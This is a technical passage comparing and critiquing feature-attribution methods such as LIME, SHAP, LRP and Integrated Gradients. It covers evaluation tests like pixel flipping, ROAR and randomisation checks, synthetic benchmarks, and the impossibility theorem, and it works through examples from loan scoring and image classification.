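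Suppose LIME's top three features for a refused applicant are income (−), loan size (−) and age (+), while SHAP's are income (−), age (−) and loan size (−). Feature agreement is 1 because both lists contain the same features. Sign agreement is 2/3 because age has opposite signs, and rank agreement is 1/3 because only income has the same rank in both. A loan officer who checks only which features appear would miss the disagreement about age.

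These measures also need a comparison with chance. For the COMPAS records, Krishna and colleagues used seven features and compared the top five. Two random rankings would share 5/7 (about 0.71) of their top five on average, so a feature agreement of 0.7 would be no better than chance.

One study ran six explanation methods on models for tables, text and images. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. Disagreement was stronger on German Credit, which has 20 features. It was also at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression.

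Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different quantities. The gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. For example, in a linear score, income might have a weight of 0.1 and a value of 6, and a permanent job a weight of 0.4 and a value of 1. The gradient then ranks the job first (0.4 against 0.1), while gradient times input ranks income first (0.6 against 0.4). Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures how fast the score would change with each input, and gradient times input measures how much of the score each input supplies.

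On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored the same outlined regions. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the difference in size between regions and pixels may explain the gap. But the two pairs also use different methods, and Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad disagreed on tabular data too, so the comparison can't show whether the gap comes from the size difference or the methods.

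The team then showed pairs of conflicting explanations of COMPAS predictions to 25 researchers and practitioners. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and about another third concerned how well the explanation fitted their intuition. In a further 23%, participants said that LIME and SHAP are better for tabular data, often with no other argument. Some participants therefore settled disagreements by the usual match between method and data type, without testing either explanation.

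The study's most quoted figure, that 86% of responses showed no principled way to resolve disagreements, comes from 14 people. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no answer, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. Fourteen people are too few for a precise percentage, but the result fits the reasons given in the larger group.

Two explanations can disagree without either being wrong. In the job and home example, the marginal and conditional Shapley values differ although both are exact. Agreement is weak evidence that explanations are right, since LIME and KernelSHAP both run the model on unrealistic inputs and can make the same errors as a result. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) calls agreement between methods a circular test because methods score well by resembling each other.

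Another quick check compares explanations of nearly identical inputs. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, make 20 slightly altered copies of each case and record the average and largest change in the explanation. A large change is a warning sign if the model's output has barely changed. But an explanation that never changes gets a perfect score, even if it is unrelated to the model.

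### Deleting the highest-ranked features

If an explanation has found the features that matter, removing them should change the prediction quickly. For images, researchers call this test pixel flipping:

1. Rank the pixels, patches or columns by their attribution.
2. Replace the highest-ranked one, run the model and record the probability of the original class.
3. Continue down the ranking, leaving the earlier replacements in place.
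4. Measure the area under the resulting curve, and compare it with the area for a random ranking.

Here are two rankings of the same three patches:

| Patches removed | Probability under ranking A | Probability under ranking B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Joining the points with straight lines and treating the whole removal as one unit wide gives ranking A an area of (0.90/2 + 0.50 + 0.30 + 0.20/2)/3 = 0.45 and ranking B an area of (0.90/2 + 0.80 + 0.60 + 0.20/2)/3 = 0.65. Ranking A is better because it places the influential patches earlier. Both curves end at 0.20 because the same patches have been removed by then.

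The result is bad if the curve falls no faster than the curve for a random ranking. Readers also have to check whether a paper reports the area under or over the curve. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), which applied the test to image regions, measured the area over the curve, so a larger number is better.

The main weakness is that the choice of replacement value can reverse the result. For example, suppose a loan model's score is 0.3 × job + 0.01 × age. An applicant aged 40 with a permanent job (job = 1) scores 0.70. One explanation ranks her age first and another ranks her job first.

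If the test replaces values with zero, removing age lowers the score to 0.30 and removing the job lowers it to 0.40. The age-first ranking does better, with a smaller area (0.325 against 0.375). If the test instead replaces values with averages, where half of applicants have permanent jobs and the average age is 38, removing age lowers the score only to 0.68, while removing the job lowers it to 0.55. The job-first ranking then does better, with an area of about 0.58 against 0.65.

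The model and the two explanations haven't changed. The Shapley values are 0.40 for age and 0.30 for the job with a baseline of zero, and 0.02 and 0.15 with a baseline of averages. Each version of the test favours the explanation whose baseline matches the test's replacement value. If a bank explains its decisions using average applicants as the baseline and then tests those explanations with zeros, it is partly testing whether the two settings match.

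The same thing happens with photographs. If the test paints patches black, a heatmap that correctly picks out a black dog may do worse than one that picks out the snow around it. White patches would have the opposite effect. Black squares also distort a ResNet's predictions, so the prediction curve can fall quickly under almost any ranking of the patches. A tester should therefore choose the replacements before seeing the results, try at least two, and distrust any difference between methods that appears with only one replacement.

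The area also depends only on the order of the features, so attributions of 0.40 and 0.39 for two columns give the same area as 0.78 and 0.01. A companion measure, the faithfulness estimate, measures whether larger attributions go with larger changes in the prediction, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Pereira and colleagues used both measures on 32 tabular datasets with between four and 1,776 features. The software for the deletion test was built for images, so they reshaped each row and treated its columns as pixels. They tested LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation, which removes one feature at a time. More accurate models did not always have better explanations. Explanation quality seemed to depend more on the dataset's complexity and how its features were distributed. A bank therefore can't assume that an accurate model will have faithful explanations, or that a method that scored well on another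 lender's records will score well on its own.

### Retraining after removal

A deletion test can't tell whether the prediction changed because information disappeared or because the altered input looked strange. Remove and retrain (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, tries to separate these causes by letting the model learn from altered data. Katakam applied it to tables as follows:

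1. Explain every training case and average the attributions to get one ranking of the columns.
2. Replace the top 5% of columns with their averages, in both the training and the test data.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered data.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test data, and repeat with 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% of the columns.

If the ranking is faithful, accuracy should fall quickly. The replacement values appear in every case used to train the new model, so they are no longer unusual inputs. Any loss of accuracy is therefore better evidence that the columns carried useful information.

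But retraining lets the model find a substitute. Suppose that whether applicants repay depends only on having a permanent job, and that the applicants with permanent jobs are exactly those who own homes. The original model uses only the job column, and an explanation correctly ranks it first. When that column is removed, the retrained model uses home ownership instead and is just as accurate. Because accuracy doesn't fall, ROAR would count the correct explanation as a failure.

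Katakam saw signs of this on census records with 104 columns. After he removed the top 5% to 10% of columns and retrained the models, accuracy rose from 81.5% to about 82% for four of the five methods. He suggests the retrained models had switched to correlated columns.

The five methods nearly tied over the full range of removals, from 0% to 50%. The area under the accuracy curve ranged from 0.394 to 0.401 on the census records and from 0.374 to 0.383 on the credit card records (lower is better). Integrated Gradients ranked first on the census data, and LIME ranked first on the credit data. Katakam concludes that all five find comparably important features.

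Alternatively, the test may have had little chance of separating them. Average accuracy, calculated by dividing each area by the 0.5 width of the removal range, was only 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points below the original model's. Because the columns overlap so much, even a poor ranking may do little worse than a good one.

ROAR also provides little evidence about the refused applicant's case, because in this version it tests an average ranking for all applicants and measures the accuracy of new models rather than the one that refused her. It also requires access to the training data. Katakam's comparison took 200 training runs and about seven hours on one graphics card, which is manageable for small tabular networks, but large image classifiers would need far more computation.

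### Randomising the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposes a different kind of check, the parameter randomisation test. It compares a heatmap from the trained network with heatmaps from copies whose weights have been randomised. The weights hold what the network has learned, so randomising them should change the explanation. The tester can randomise all the weights at once, work down layer by layer from the output, or randomise only one layer.

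For the linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient explanation is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights always changes the explanation. A heatmap that stays almost the same after the weights are randomised is a bad result. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that Adebayo and colleagues found this fault in guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that blocks negative signals as they pass back to the pixels.

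The same review describes a data randomisation test, in which the tester shuffles the training labels, trains another network and compares its heatmaps with the originals. This version also suits tabular data. The bank could shuffle "repaid" and "defaulted" among past applicants, retrain its tree ensemble and check that the attributions change.

The two-input network from the section on LRP shows how a propagation rule can fail. Both of its hidden units have an activation of 3 and an output weight of 1, and the basic and positive-only rules each rank x₁ first.

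Changing the output weights to 2 and −1 makes the score 2 × 3 − 3 = 3. Near this input, the two effects of x₁ cancel, so the new score depends only on x₂. The basic rule correctly assigns 0 to x₁ and 3 to x₂. The positive-only rule, applied in both layers, ignores the negative weight and assigns 2 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. It still ranks x₁ first, although x₁ no longer affects the score.

In full-sized networks, Sixt and two colleagues found in 2020 that heatmaps from several propagation methods, including common versions of LRP, barely changed when the later layers were changed. DeepLIFT, which passes back differences from a reference input, was an exception. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that randomisation changed the heatmaps from DeepLIFT and from the other methods it tested that leave gradients unmodified. For Integrated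 Gradients on an image network, randomising the last layer alone reduced the rank correlation between old and new heatmaps almost to zero.

However, such a large change may not mean that the explanation method is good. The same paper suggests that random weights make the network less smooth and its gradients noisier. Two maps of pure noise have a rank correlation near zero, so a method that produced random numbers would pass the test.

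Binder and colleagues made a similar objection in 2023, arguing against using the test to decide which methods to keep. They showed that uninformative maps can score very well, and that the test ranked methods differently from deletion tests. They also noted that randomising the upper layers leaves the activations below them intact. A neuron that was strongly active is still likely to contribute strongly to the output, so even a faithful heatmap should keep some of its original pattern. Binder helped invent LRP and so had a stake in the result, but this doesn't weaken the argument that uninformative maps can score well.

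The test result also depends on the choice of pictures. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) placed several objects in each picture and trained networks to label only one of them. The trained networks' heatmaps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked clearly different from those of a random network. Even guided backpropagation passed this test. The heatmaps may be harder to tell apart when a photograph has a single central object, because a random network can also respond strongly to that object's edges.

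The positive-only rule's insensitivity is a real fault, as the small network shows, and Binder and colleagues' objections do not remove it. But nobody has established how much a faithful heatmap should change, so the amount of change is a poor basis for ranking methods whose heatmaps do respond. Someone using LRP can run the test on their own network with their own combination of rules. They should discard the heatmap for "dog" if it stays the same after they randomise every layer. A change does not show that the original heatmap was right, so they would still need another test for that.

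### Benchmarks with known answers

Nobody knows the correct attribution on real data, but researchers can build an artificial problem where it is known and count how often each method finds it.

In CLEVR-XAI, the image benchmark on which LRP did well, a network answers questions about artificial scenes. For a question about the colour of the small sphere, the expected explanation is the sphere's pixels. One score is the share of positive relevance that falls inside the object. If the object has k pixels, another score counts how many of the k highest-ranked pixels fall inside it.

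The outline of the sphere, however, marks the region a network should use, and a trained network may instead rely on a shortcut elsewhere in the image. A heatmap can also highlight the right object without reflecting the network's answer, as Sixt and Landgraf found for the positive-only rule. A good location score therefore supports claims about where the evidence lies much more than claims about why the network produced its answer.

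One way round the shortcut problem is to write the network by hand. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, pair artificial datasets with small networks whose weights they set themselves, mostly for tables. Each pair tests one kind of behaviour, as a software engineer would test one function of a program:

- In the interaction test, the weight of one column depends on another. Salary might count for more in a credit score if the client is older.
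- In the cancellation test, one column switches off the effect of another. A normal temperature might lower a patient's estimated risk, unless the patient has just taken a drug that reduces fever.
- In the zero-value test, a value of zero is important evidence, as a heart rate of zero would be.

Gradient times input fails the zero-value test because multiplying by an input of zero always gives a score of zero. The basic LRP rule has the same fault in a ReLU network. Users can learn exactly what to look out for from a failure like this, but not from an average score over thousands of cases. The tests also helped Lee and colleagues find a discrepancy in how a popular explanation library implemented a method. But real models are much larger and mix many behaviours, so passing every unit test doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation of the bank's model.

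Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, keep the trained model and change its input to measure how important each feature really is. They build on a set of images of artificial birds made of separate parts. Removing a bird's wings leaves a clean picture of a wingless bird, with no black square where the wings were, and the importance of the wings is the change in the model's output, f(x) − f(x without wings). They extended this idea to black-and-white images, tables and time series, tested nine explanation methods, and report significant limitations in current techniques.

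This answer reflects the model's behaviour, even if the model has learned something foolish, but it still depends on how importance is defined. For example, a bank might approve anyone who has a permanent job or a home. If an applicant has both, removing either one leaves her approved, so each gets an importance of 0. Shapley values with "no job, no home" as the baseline give each 0.5. A benchmark based on single removals would mark the Shapley values as wrong, even though they measure something different.

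Katakam's benchmark, also from 2026, is the most detailed of these for tables. It has three artificial tasks, each with 5,000 cases, 20 columns and three classes. On the linear task, five columns determine the class and the other 15 are noise. The remaining tasks use curved functions and products of columns. Katakam trained neural networks on them and measured how closely each method's ranking matched the reference answer. The figures are rank correlations, averaged over four repetitions:

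| Method | Linear task | Curved functions | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG (Katakam's own) | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 |
| Gradient times input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 |

LIME beats SHAP on the linear task but loses badly on the interaction task. This makes sense because LIME's linear formula suits a linear problem but can't represent a product of two columns. A single score for "tabular data" would hide this reversal. A bank whose model relies heavily on interactions has good reason to discount a benchmark in which LIME does well on simpler models.

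Katakam's own method comes first on all three tasks, but this calls for some caution because the benchmark defines importance in much the same way as the method on the two non-linear tasks. The method multiplies a filtered gradient by each value's distance from the average. The reference answer for those two tasks is also a gradient multiplied by the input, calculated from the formula that generated the data. Gradient times input has the same form and still did poorly, so the filter seems to help, but SHAP might do better against another definition of importance.

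The reference answers also describe the formula behind the data, which the networks may not have learned exactly. On the interaction task, SHAP assigned about half of its total attribution to the 14 noise columns, which Katakam counts as error. But the training labels contained random noise, and the networks reached 100% accuracy on the training data, so they had fitted some of that noise and may well have used the noise columns to do it. In that case, some of the attribution counted as error would correctly reflect how the overfitted networks made their predictions.

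The comparison also covered only neural networks, not the tree ensembles that banks often use, so it can't show how TreeSHAP would compare with LIME on the bank's model.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask what anyone can learn about a model from its attributions alone. Their main theorem assumes a method that satisfies two common requirements and shows that its output may still be uninformative about the model's behaviour near a particular case. The theorem is easy to misquote as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is how Sarpong and Commey describe it.

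The requirements are:

- Completeness, known as efficiency for Shapley values: the attributions add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

Suppose a user wants to choose between two claims about how the model responds when one feature changes slightly, such as "a higher income raises the score" and "a higher income lowers it". The user sees only the attributions for one applicant and applies any decision rule to them. Specificity is the rule's lowest chance of being right among all models for which the first claim is true. Sensitivity is its lowest chance of being right among all models for which the second is true. The theorem states that

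specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss is right half the time for both kinds of model, and no rule can guarantee better than that for both. If a rule is right at least 90% of the time for every model of one kind, it must be right at most 10% of the time for some model of the other kind.

The proof builds pairs of models that behave differently near the applicant but have the same attribution. Suppose income is the only feature. Model A gives a score of 0.7 at an income of 3,000, and its score rises as income increases from there. Model B also gives 0.7 at 3,000, but its score falls. Both models can still have an average score of 0.5, because their scores at other incomes can vary freely. Completeness then requires the attribution to be 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2 for both models, so the attribution can't show whether a raise would help.

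The theorem depends on two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary around the applicant's value, and the baseline must include values outside the small range in question. Second, the set of possible models must be rich enough to combine any chosen behaviour near the applicant with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks meet the second condition, but linear models do not, and for linear models these methods recover the right answer.

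These conditions leave several cases outside the theorem. Marginal Shapley values and Integrated Gradients are complete and linear, but conditional Shapley values need not be linear in this sense, since they gave 0.15 to home ownership in a model that used only the job. LRP's relevance adds up to the score itself instead of its difference from an average, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to LRP either. A method outside the theorem can still be unreliable, as the randomisation tests show for some LRP rules.

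The result is also about the worst case over all allowed models. It doesn't prove that a particular SHAP explanation is wrong, or that attributions fail to do what they are defined to do, such as divide the gap between a score and an average among the features. To see how much the worst case matters in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used the attributions to guess whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance in almost every experiment.

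Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, probably because the questions concerned small changes and the networks were fairly simple. On images, every method was close to chance. But the image test used individual pixels, and people usually read heatmaps by region, so the result is weaker evidence against using a heatmap to find a dog or a watermark. For the refused applicant, the tabular result means that a Shapley value of −0.13 for income does not guarantee that earning more would improve her score.

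### Changing the input and running the model again

To find out what would happen if one feature changed, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing it and running the model. In their experiments, they got the true answers by making 20 copies of a case and moving one feature up or down by up to 10% of its range. The bank could do this for all 12 columns with 240 runs. If the score rises steadily as income increases, the loan officer can tell the applicant so without interpreting an attribution.

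The same approach confirmed the role of the source tag in the horse photographs, and it can guarantee a minimum probability of detecting an effect. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and the user wants to detect an effect of more than 1% when a feature changes by up to 5%. By the paper's formula, n random trials detect such an effect with a probability of at least 1 − 0.6ⁿ, which is about 92% for five trials. If the feature has no effect, the test never reports one.

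The number of runs needed grows quickly when several features have to change together. For ten watermark pixels, the paper's example takes about 20,000 runs to exceed 90%. Testing one column at a time takes far fewer runs, but it can miss an effect that appears only when two columns change together, such as a higher income combined with a smaller loan. The altered inputs also have to make sense. If the form includes both income and the ratio of loan to income, raising the income without recalculating the ratio describes an applicant who can't exist, and the model's output for that applicant may not be useful to the real applicant.

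## Applying each approach to the other kind of data

Binder has doubts about using Shapley values outside tables because they require running the model on subsets of features. He asks how anyone would remove a region from an image, part of a sentence or an interval from a time series. Removing part of a molecule may leave something implausible. He adds that Shapley values lose their guarantee of optimality when the user has to approximate them, as with any photograph.

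Tables and images don't differ quite as sharply as the argument implies. Closely related columns cause a similar problem in tables, because the bank's model will run on a student with a surgeon's salary, but its output may mean little. A vision transformer, by contrast, can leave out patches of a photograph. Even if Binder is right about Shapley values on images, that is no reason to avoid LRP on tables.

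The two methods can also disagree when both are easy to compute. In the small network from the section on LRP, with inputs x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the Shapley values with a baseline of zero are 5.5 and 0.5. The basic LRP rule gives 6 and 0, and the positive-only rule gives 5 and 1. Changing the Shapley baseline to (1, 0) gives 3 and 0, because the output at that baseline is already 3 and x₂ has no effect when x₁ is 1 or 2. The results differ because each calculation defines an input's contribution differently, and they would be the same whether the inputs were two columns or two pixels.

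### LRP on customer records

In *Explaining Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data Using Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Ullah and colleagues (2021) ran LRP on two public tables. They believed they were the first to use it on tabular data. One table describes telephone customers who may cancel their contracts. Its 19 columns become 28 when some categories get their own yes/no columns. The other table has 30 columns and lists credit card transactions, a small share of which are fraudulent.

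Ullah and colleagues trained a network with three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. Its filters slide along the row and cover three neighbouring columns at a time. They justify this by comparing a table to an image, since both are grids of numbers. But a table's columns can be in any order, so the combinations these filters detect depend partly on the order used in the file. LRP works just as well on a network whose neurons each receive every column.

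For one customer who the network predicted would leave, the heatmap highlighted a month-to-month contract, high monthly charges, fibre-optic internet, no phone service and being a senior citizen. A manager can read this as easily as a list of Shapley values. The fraud heatmap is much harder to use because 28 of the 30 columns are anonymous mixtures of the original ones. Shapley values would be just as hard to interpret, since the difficulty comes from the columns themselves.

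On the same laptop, one explanation took 1–2 seconds with LRP, 22 seconds with LIME and 108 seconds with KernelSHAP. This gap depends on the model. If the team had used a tree ensemble, LRP would not have run, while TreeSHAP would probably have taken a fraction of a second.

All three methods ranked five of the same features among their top eight in the customer data. Three random selections of eight features from 28 would share only about 0.7 features on average (8 × (8/28)²), so the agreement is well above chance. The team also calls LRP more effective than LIME and SHAP, but agreement between the methods can't establish that one is more effective than the others.

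They then tested LRP's choices by retraining on 16 columns, the eight that mattered most for customers the network correctly predicted would leave and the eight for those it correctly predicted would stay. The best new network was 85.5% accurate, compared with 82.6% for the original network, which used all 28 columns. Logistic regression and other traditional classifiers did not do well with the same 16 columns. The network's improvement suggests that these columns carry useful information about who leaves, but the team did not retrain on columns chosen by SHAP, by LIME or at random. They also chose the columns using relevance scores from test records, which can inflate later results on the same records.

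An indirect comparison is less favourable to LRP. In a ReLU network, LRP's basic rule gives the same result as gradient times input, which scored 0.035 to 0.121 lower than SHAP in rank correlation on Katakam's three artificial tables. If his networks used only ReLU, the basic rule would have scored lower by about as much. This supports using SHAP for such tables, but the comparison doesn't cover the epsilon and gamma rules, which might do better.

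### Trees and other models without layers

LRP fails on the bank's tree ensemble because a tree doesn't add up amounts from the columns as a neuron does. In a tree, income only determines which branch the applicant follows. If the test is whether income is below 2,000, incomes of 500 and 1,999 lead to the same branch. The leaf at the end holds a constant, and no part of that constant came from the income.

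It's possible to rewrite a tree as a network, but the explanation then depends on how someone writes it. Suppose a tree approves only applicants with both a permanent job and a home. For answers coded as 0 or 1, this small ReLU network computes the same decision:

output = max(0, home) − max(0, home − job)

For an applicant with both a job and a home, the first term is 1 and the second is 0, so LRP gives all the relevance to the home. Swapping "home" and "job" in the formula leaves every decision unchanged, but LRP now gives all the relevance to the job. Shapley values with a baseline of "no job, no home" give ½ to each in both versions, because they depend only on the outputs. For a tree ensemble, TreeSHAP with feature independence enforced is therefore a better choice than converting the ensemble to a network and applying LRP.

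Other models are more natural to rewrite. The k-means method assigns each case to the group with the nearest centre. Suppose a bank has two groups of customers, with average incomes of 3,000 and 1,000 and an average loan of 1,000 in both. In thousands, the centres are μ₁ = (3, 1) and μ₂ = (1, 1). A customer at x = (4, 1) has a squared distance of 1 from the first centre and 9 from the second, so the evidence for the first group is 9 − 1 = 8. The squared terms cancel in this difference, which leaves a weighted sum:

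‖x − μ₂‖² − ‖x − μ₁‖² = 2(μ₁ − μ₂) · (x − m)

Here m = (2, 1) is the point halfway between the centres. Income contributes 2 × 2 × (4 − 2) = 8, and the loan contributes 0. With more groups, another layer selects the smallest of these differences. This turns the model from a list of centres for a table into a small network with amounts that LRP can divide.

### Filling part of a photograph with likely contents

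Luisa Zintgraf and colleagues brought a probabilistic approach to images in 2017 with prediction difference analysis. The method slides a small window across the picture. At each position, it draws several likely contents for the window based on the surrounding pixels, runs the network on each version and averages the class probabilities. The window's score is the resulting drop in log-odds:

score = log₂[p / (1 − p)] − log₂[p′ / (1 − p′)]

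where p is the probability for the original picture and p′ is the average after the replacements. If the probability of "dog" falls from 0.90 to 0.60, the score is log₂ 9 − log₂ 1.5 ≈ 2.6. A negative score means that the window held evidence against the class.

In one respect, images suit this method better than tables do. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, and a collection of photographs contains millions of small patches to learn from, whereas the bank may have no other applicant who matches on 11 columns. But because neighbouring pixels are similar, replacing a single pixel barely changes the picture, so the method uses windows of pixels.

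The method takes a lot of computation. A 10-by-10 window has 215 × 215 = 46,225 positions in a 224-by-224 picture. With ten replacements at each position, VGG-16 runs 462,250 times, which takes about 7,000 trillion multiply-and-add operations. The method can also miss duplicated evidence. If either of the dog's eyes is enough for the network, replacing one eye at a time doesn't change the output, and both eyes get a low score.

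Realistic infilling can also restore the dog's hidden snout, so the score barely changes even if the network relies heavily on the snout. Conditional expectations cause a similar problem in tabular data. This part of the problem comes from asking how the score changes under realistic infilling, so a better image generator won't remove it.

### Shapley values for image regions

Shapley values can handle duplicated evidence because they measure what each region adds when others are hidden. With 196 patches, the user has to sample subsets. Running a sample of 2,000 masked pictures through VGG-16 takes about 31 trillion operations, far fewer than the sliding window but about 1,000 times as many as LRP.

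In the erasure test by Achtibat and colleagues on a vision transformer, KernelSHAP did better than LRP with the epsilon rule but worse than LRP with the gamma rule. For this model, choosing a good LRP rule mattered more than choosing between LRP and Shapley values.

FastSHAP, which Jethani and colleagues introduced in 2021, moves most of the cost into training. A second network, the explainer, takes a picture and outputs a value φⱼ for each region. Nobody has to calculate true Shapley values for it to learn from. Training instead minimises the average of

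[v(S) − v(∅) − Σ_{j∈S} φⱼ(x)]²

over many pictures x and random subsets S, using the same weighting of subsets as KernelSHAP. If hiding everything gives 0.1 and showing only the head and tail gives 0.7, the explainer's values for those regions should add up to about 0.6. After training, each explanation takes one pass through the explainer.

Covert, Kim and Lee adapted the idea to vision transformers in 2022 with ViT-Shapley. They first fine-tune a transformer to classify pictures with missing patches, then train an explainer on it. They reported better results than for gradient-based methods and a version of LRP. Binder's assumption is much weaker here, because the model was trained to run on a subset of patches. The success comes from the model, since a ResNet does badly on the same photographs when parts of them are covered with black squares. The method needs an extra round of training,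 and the explainer can still be wrong about a picture unlike those it was trained on.

### The same grains of wheat as a table and as pictures

In *Comparative analysis of interpretable artificial intelligence methods*, Kuszewska and Charytanowicz (2026) applied SHAP and LIME to both kinds of data but did not test LRP. They used "fidelity" to mean how well an explanation reflects the model's decision, with values closer to 1 being better.

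| Data | Model | SHAP fidelity | LIME fidelity | SHAP time (s) | LIME time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, table | Random forest | 0.881 | 0.961 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Red wine, table | Convolutional network | 0.521 | 0.350 | 3.01 | 0.24 |
| Wheat grains, table | Convolutional network | 0.671 | 0.557 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| Wheat grains, X-rays | MobileNetV2 | 0.898 | 0.318 | 13.07 | 5.76 |
| Handwritten characters | Convolutional network | 0.725 | 0.417 | 24.25 | 15.69 |
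| Brain scans | DenseNet121 | 0.804 | 0.781 | 28.29 | 43.67 |

SHAP's average fidelity was higher on the images (0.81) than on the tables (0.69), the opposite of what its usual pairing with tabular data would suggest. It scored higher than LIME on all three image datasets but lower on the iris table. These are single figures without a measure of spread, and fidelity scores for pixels and columns may not be comparable. Still, they show that SHAP can produce usable results on images, though Grad-CAM took less than half a second on each image dataset and had the highest fidelity on the brain scans, at 0.950.

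The wheat data come closest to a controlled comparison, because the table and the X-rays describe the same kinds of grain. Circumference, asymmetry coefficient and groove length contributed most to the table model's prediction for one grain. On the X-rays, the methods highlighted contours, the central groove and one side of the grain. Kuszewska and Charytanowicz see partial convergence, which is plausible, but the two models may rely on different evidence. The table model was 96% accurate and the image model 86%.

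In the wheat example, the table is easier to read because someone had already found the groove, measured it and named the column. A bright line on the X-ray doesn't show whether the groove's length, depth or position mattered. The table's advantage comes from how people prepared the data, so it would remain if they explained the table model with LRP.

### A distribution of heatmaps

LRP can also become probabilistic. An ordinary neural network has one fixed set of weights, while a Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over weights, which reflects how uncertain they are after training. Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2020), in *How Much Can I Trust You?*, used this distribution to show how uncertain a heatmap is:

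1. Draw a set of weights from the distribution.
2. Run the photograph through the resulting network and compute an LRP heatmap.
3. Repeat this 100 times.
4. For each pixel, report a percentile of its 100 relevance values.

If a pixel has positive relevance at the 5th percentile, about 95% of the heatmaps show it as supporting the class. At the 95th percentile, a pixel can have positive relevance even if only about 5% of the heatmaps show this. In a picture of a castle, standard LRP gave positive relevance to both the castle and a lamppost. At the 5th percentile, the castle's relevance stayed positive (red), while the lamppost's became negative (blue).

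The user may not need to train a Bayesian network. Many networks use dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. Leaving dropout on after training produces a slightly different network on each run, and these networks serve as approximate draws from the distribution. Most of the extra computation comes from producing 100 LRP explanations instead of one, which is still much less than prediction difference analysis requires.

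In pixel-flipping tests on 300 ImageNet photographs, the 5th percentile identified the most relevant pixels better than standard LRP. Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, then tested location on handwritten digits pasted onto photographs. They measured how well relevance ranked the digit's pixels above the background (AUC, where 0.5 is chance) and what share of the positive relevance fell on the digit. These are the results for a network with dropout:

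| Heatmap | AUC | Positive relevance on the digit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard LRP | 0.535 | 91.8% |
| Average of 100 | 0.512 | 91.4% |
| 5th percentile | 0.170 | 98.8% |
| 95th percentile | 0.858 | 87.0% |

The red areas of the 5th-percentile heatmap lie almost entirely on the digit but miss much of it. The 95th-percentile heatmap covers far more of the digit but also more of the background. The average heatmap adds almost nothing, so the useful information is in the spread. This fits a proof in the same work that, for the basic rule in a ReLU network, the average heatmap equals the heatmap of the average prediction.

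The 5th percentile wasn't always the cautious choice. With a bell curve around the trained weights as the approximate distribution, 78.3% of the 5th percentile's positive relevance fell on the digit, compared with 84.6% for standard LRP, and the result varied greatly between pictures. The quality of the intervals therefore depends on how well the sampled networks represent the real uncertainty.

On microscope images of lung tissue, the AUC for locating cancer cells was 0.653 with standard LRP, 0.720 at the 99th percentile and 0.614 at the 5th. Someone screening for small tumours would want the high percentile, while someone looking for the most certain areas would want the low one. In a network trained on the PASCAL VOC photographs, the source tag on horse images stayed relevant even at the 5th percentile, which suggests that the network's reliance on the tag was not specific to one set of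 weights.

These intervals cover uncertainty about the weights, but not faults in LRP. If a propagation rule ignores the chosen class, all 100 heatmaps can share that error and still agree closely. The method doesn't require pixels, so a bank with a neural network could compute 100 relevance values for each of the 12 columns in its data and report a range for each column.

### Transformers trained for tables

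A bank with tabular data no longer needs a tree ensemble for accurate predictions. TabPFN, the pretrained network used earlier to estimate conditional expectations, is a transformer that can also make predictions. Olsen and Christensen cite tests in which it outperformed XGBoost and CatBoost, two popular tree ensembles, on several benchmarks of small and medium-sized tables. Large tables are still harder because version 2.5 has a standard limit of 50,000 context rows, though the company version accepts up to a million.

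Such a model also has far more inputs than the new applicant's 12 columns. Its prediction also depends on 12 columns and an outcome for each past applicant in the context. With 4,096 past applicants, that makes 53,260 numbers in total, slightly more than the number of pixels in the photograph. One could in principle extend the LRP rules for attention to such a transformer, but they would have to divide relevance among the past applicants as well as the new applicant's columns.

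Removing a column is easier with TabPFN than with a tree, but the result is harder to interpret. The bank can delete income from every row, including the new one, and run TabPFN on the remaining 11 columns without retraining it. No replacement value is needed, so the output comes from a realistic row. The result measures how well the model can do without income, rather than how the original prediction used income. If home ownership predicts income, the model can use home ownership instead.

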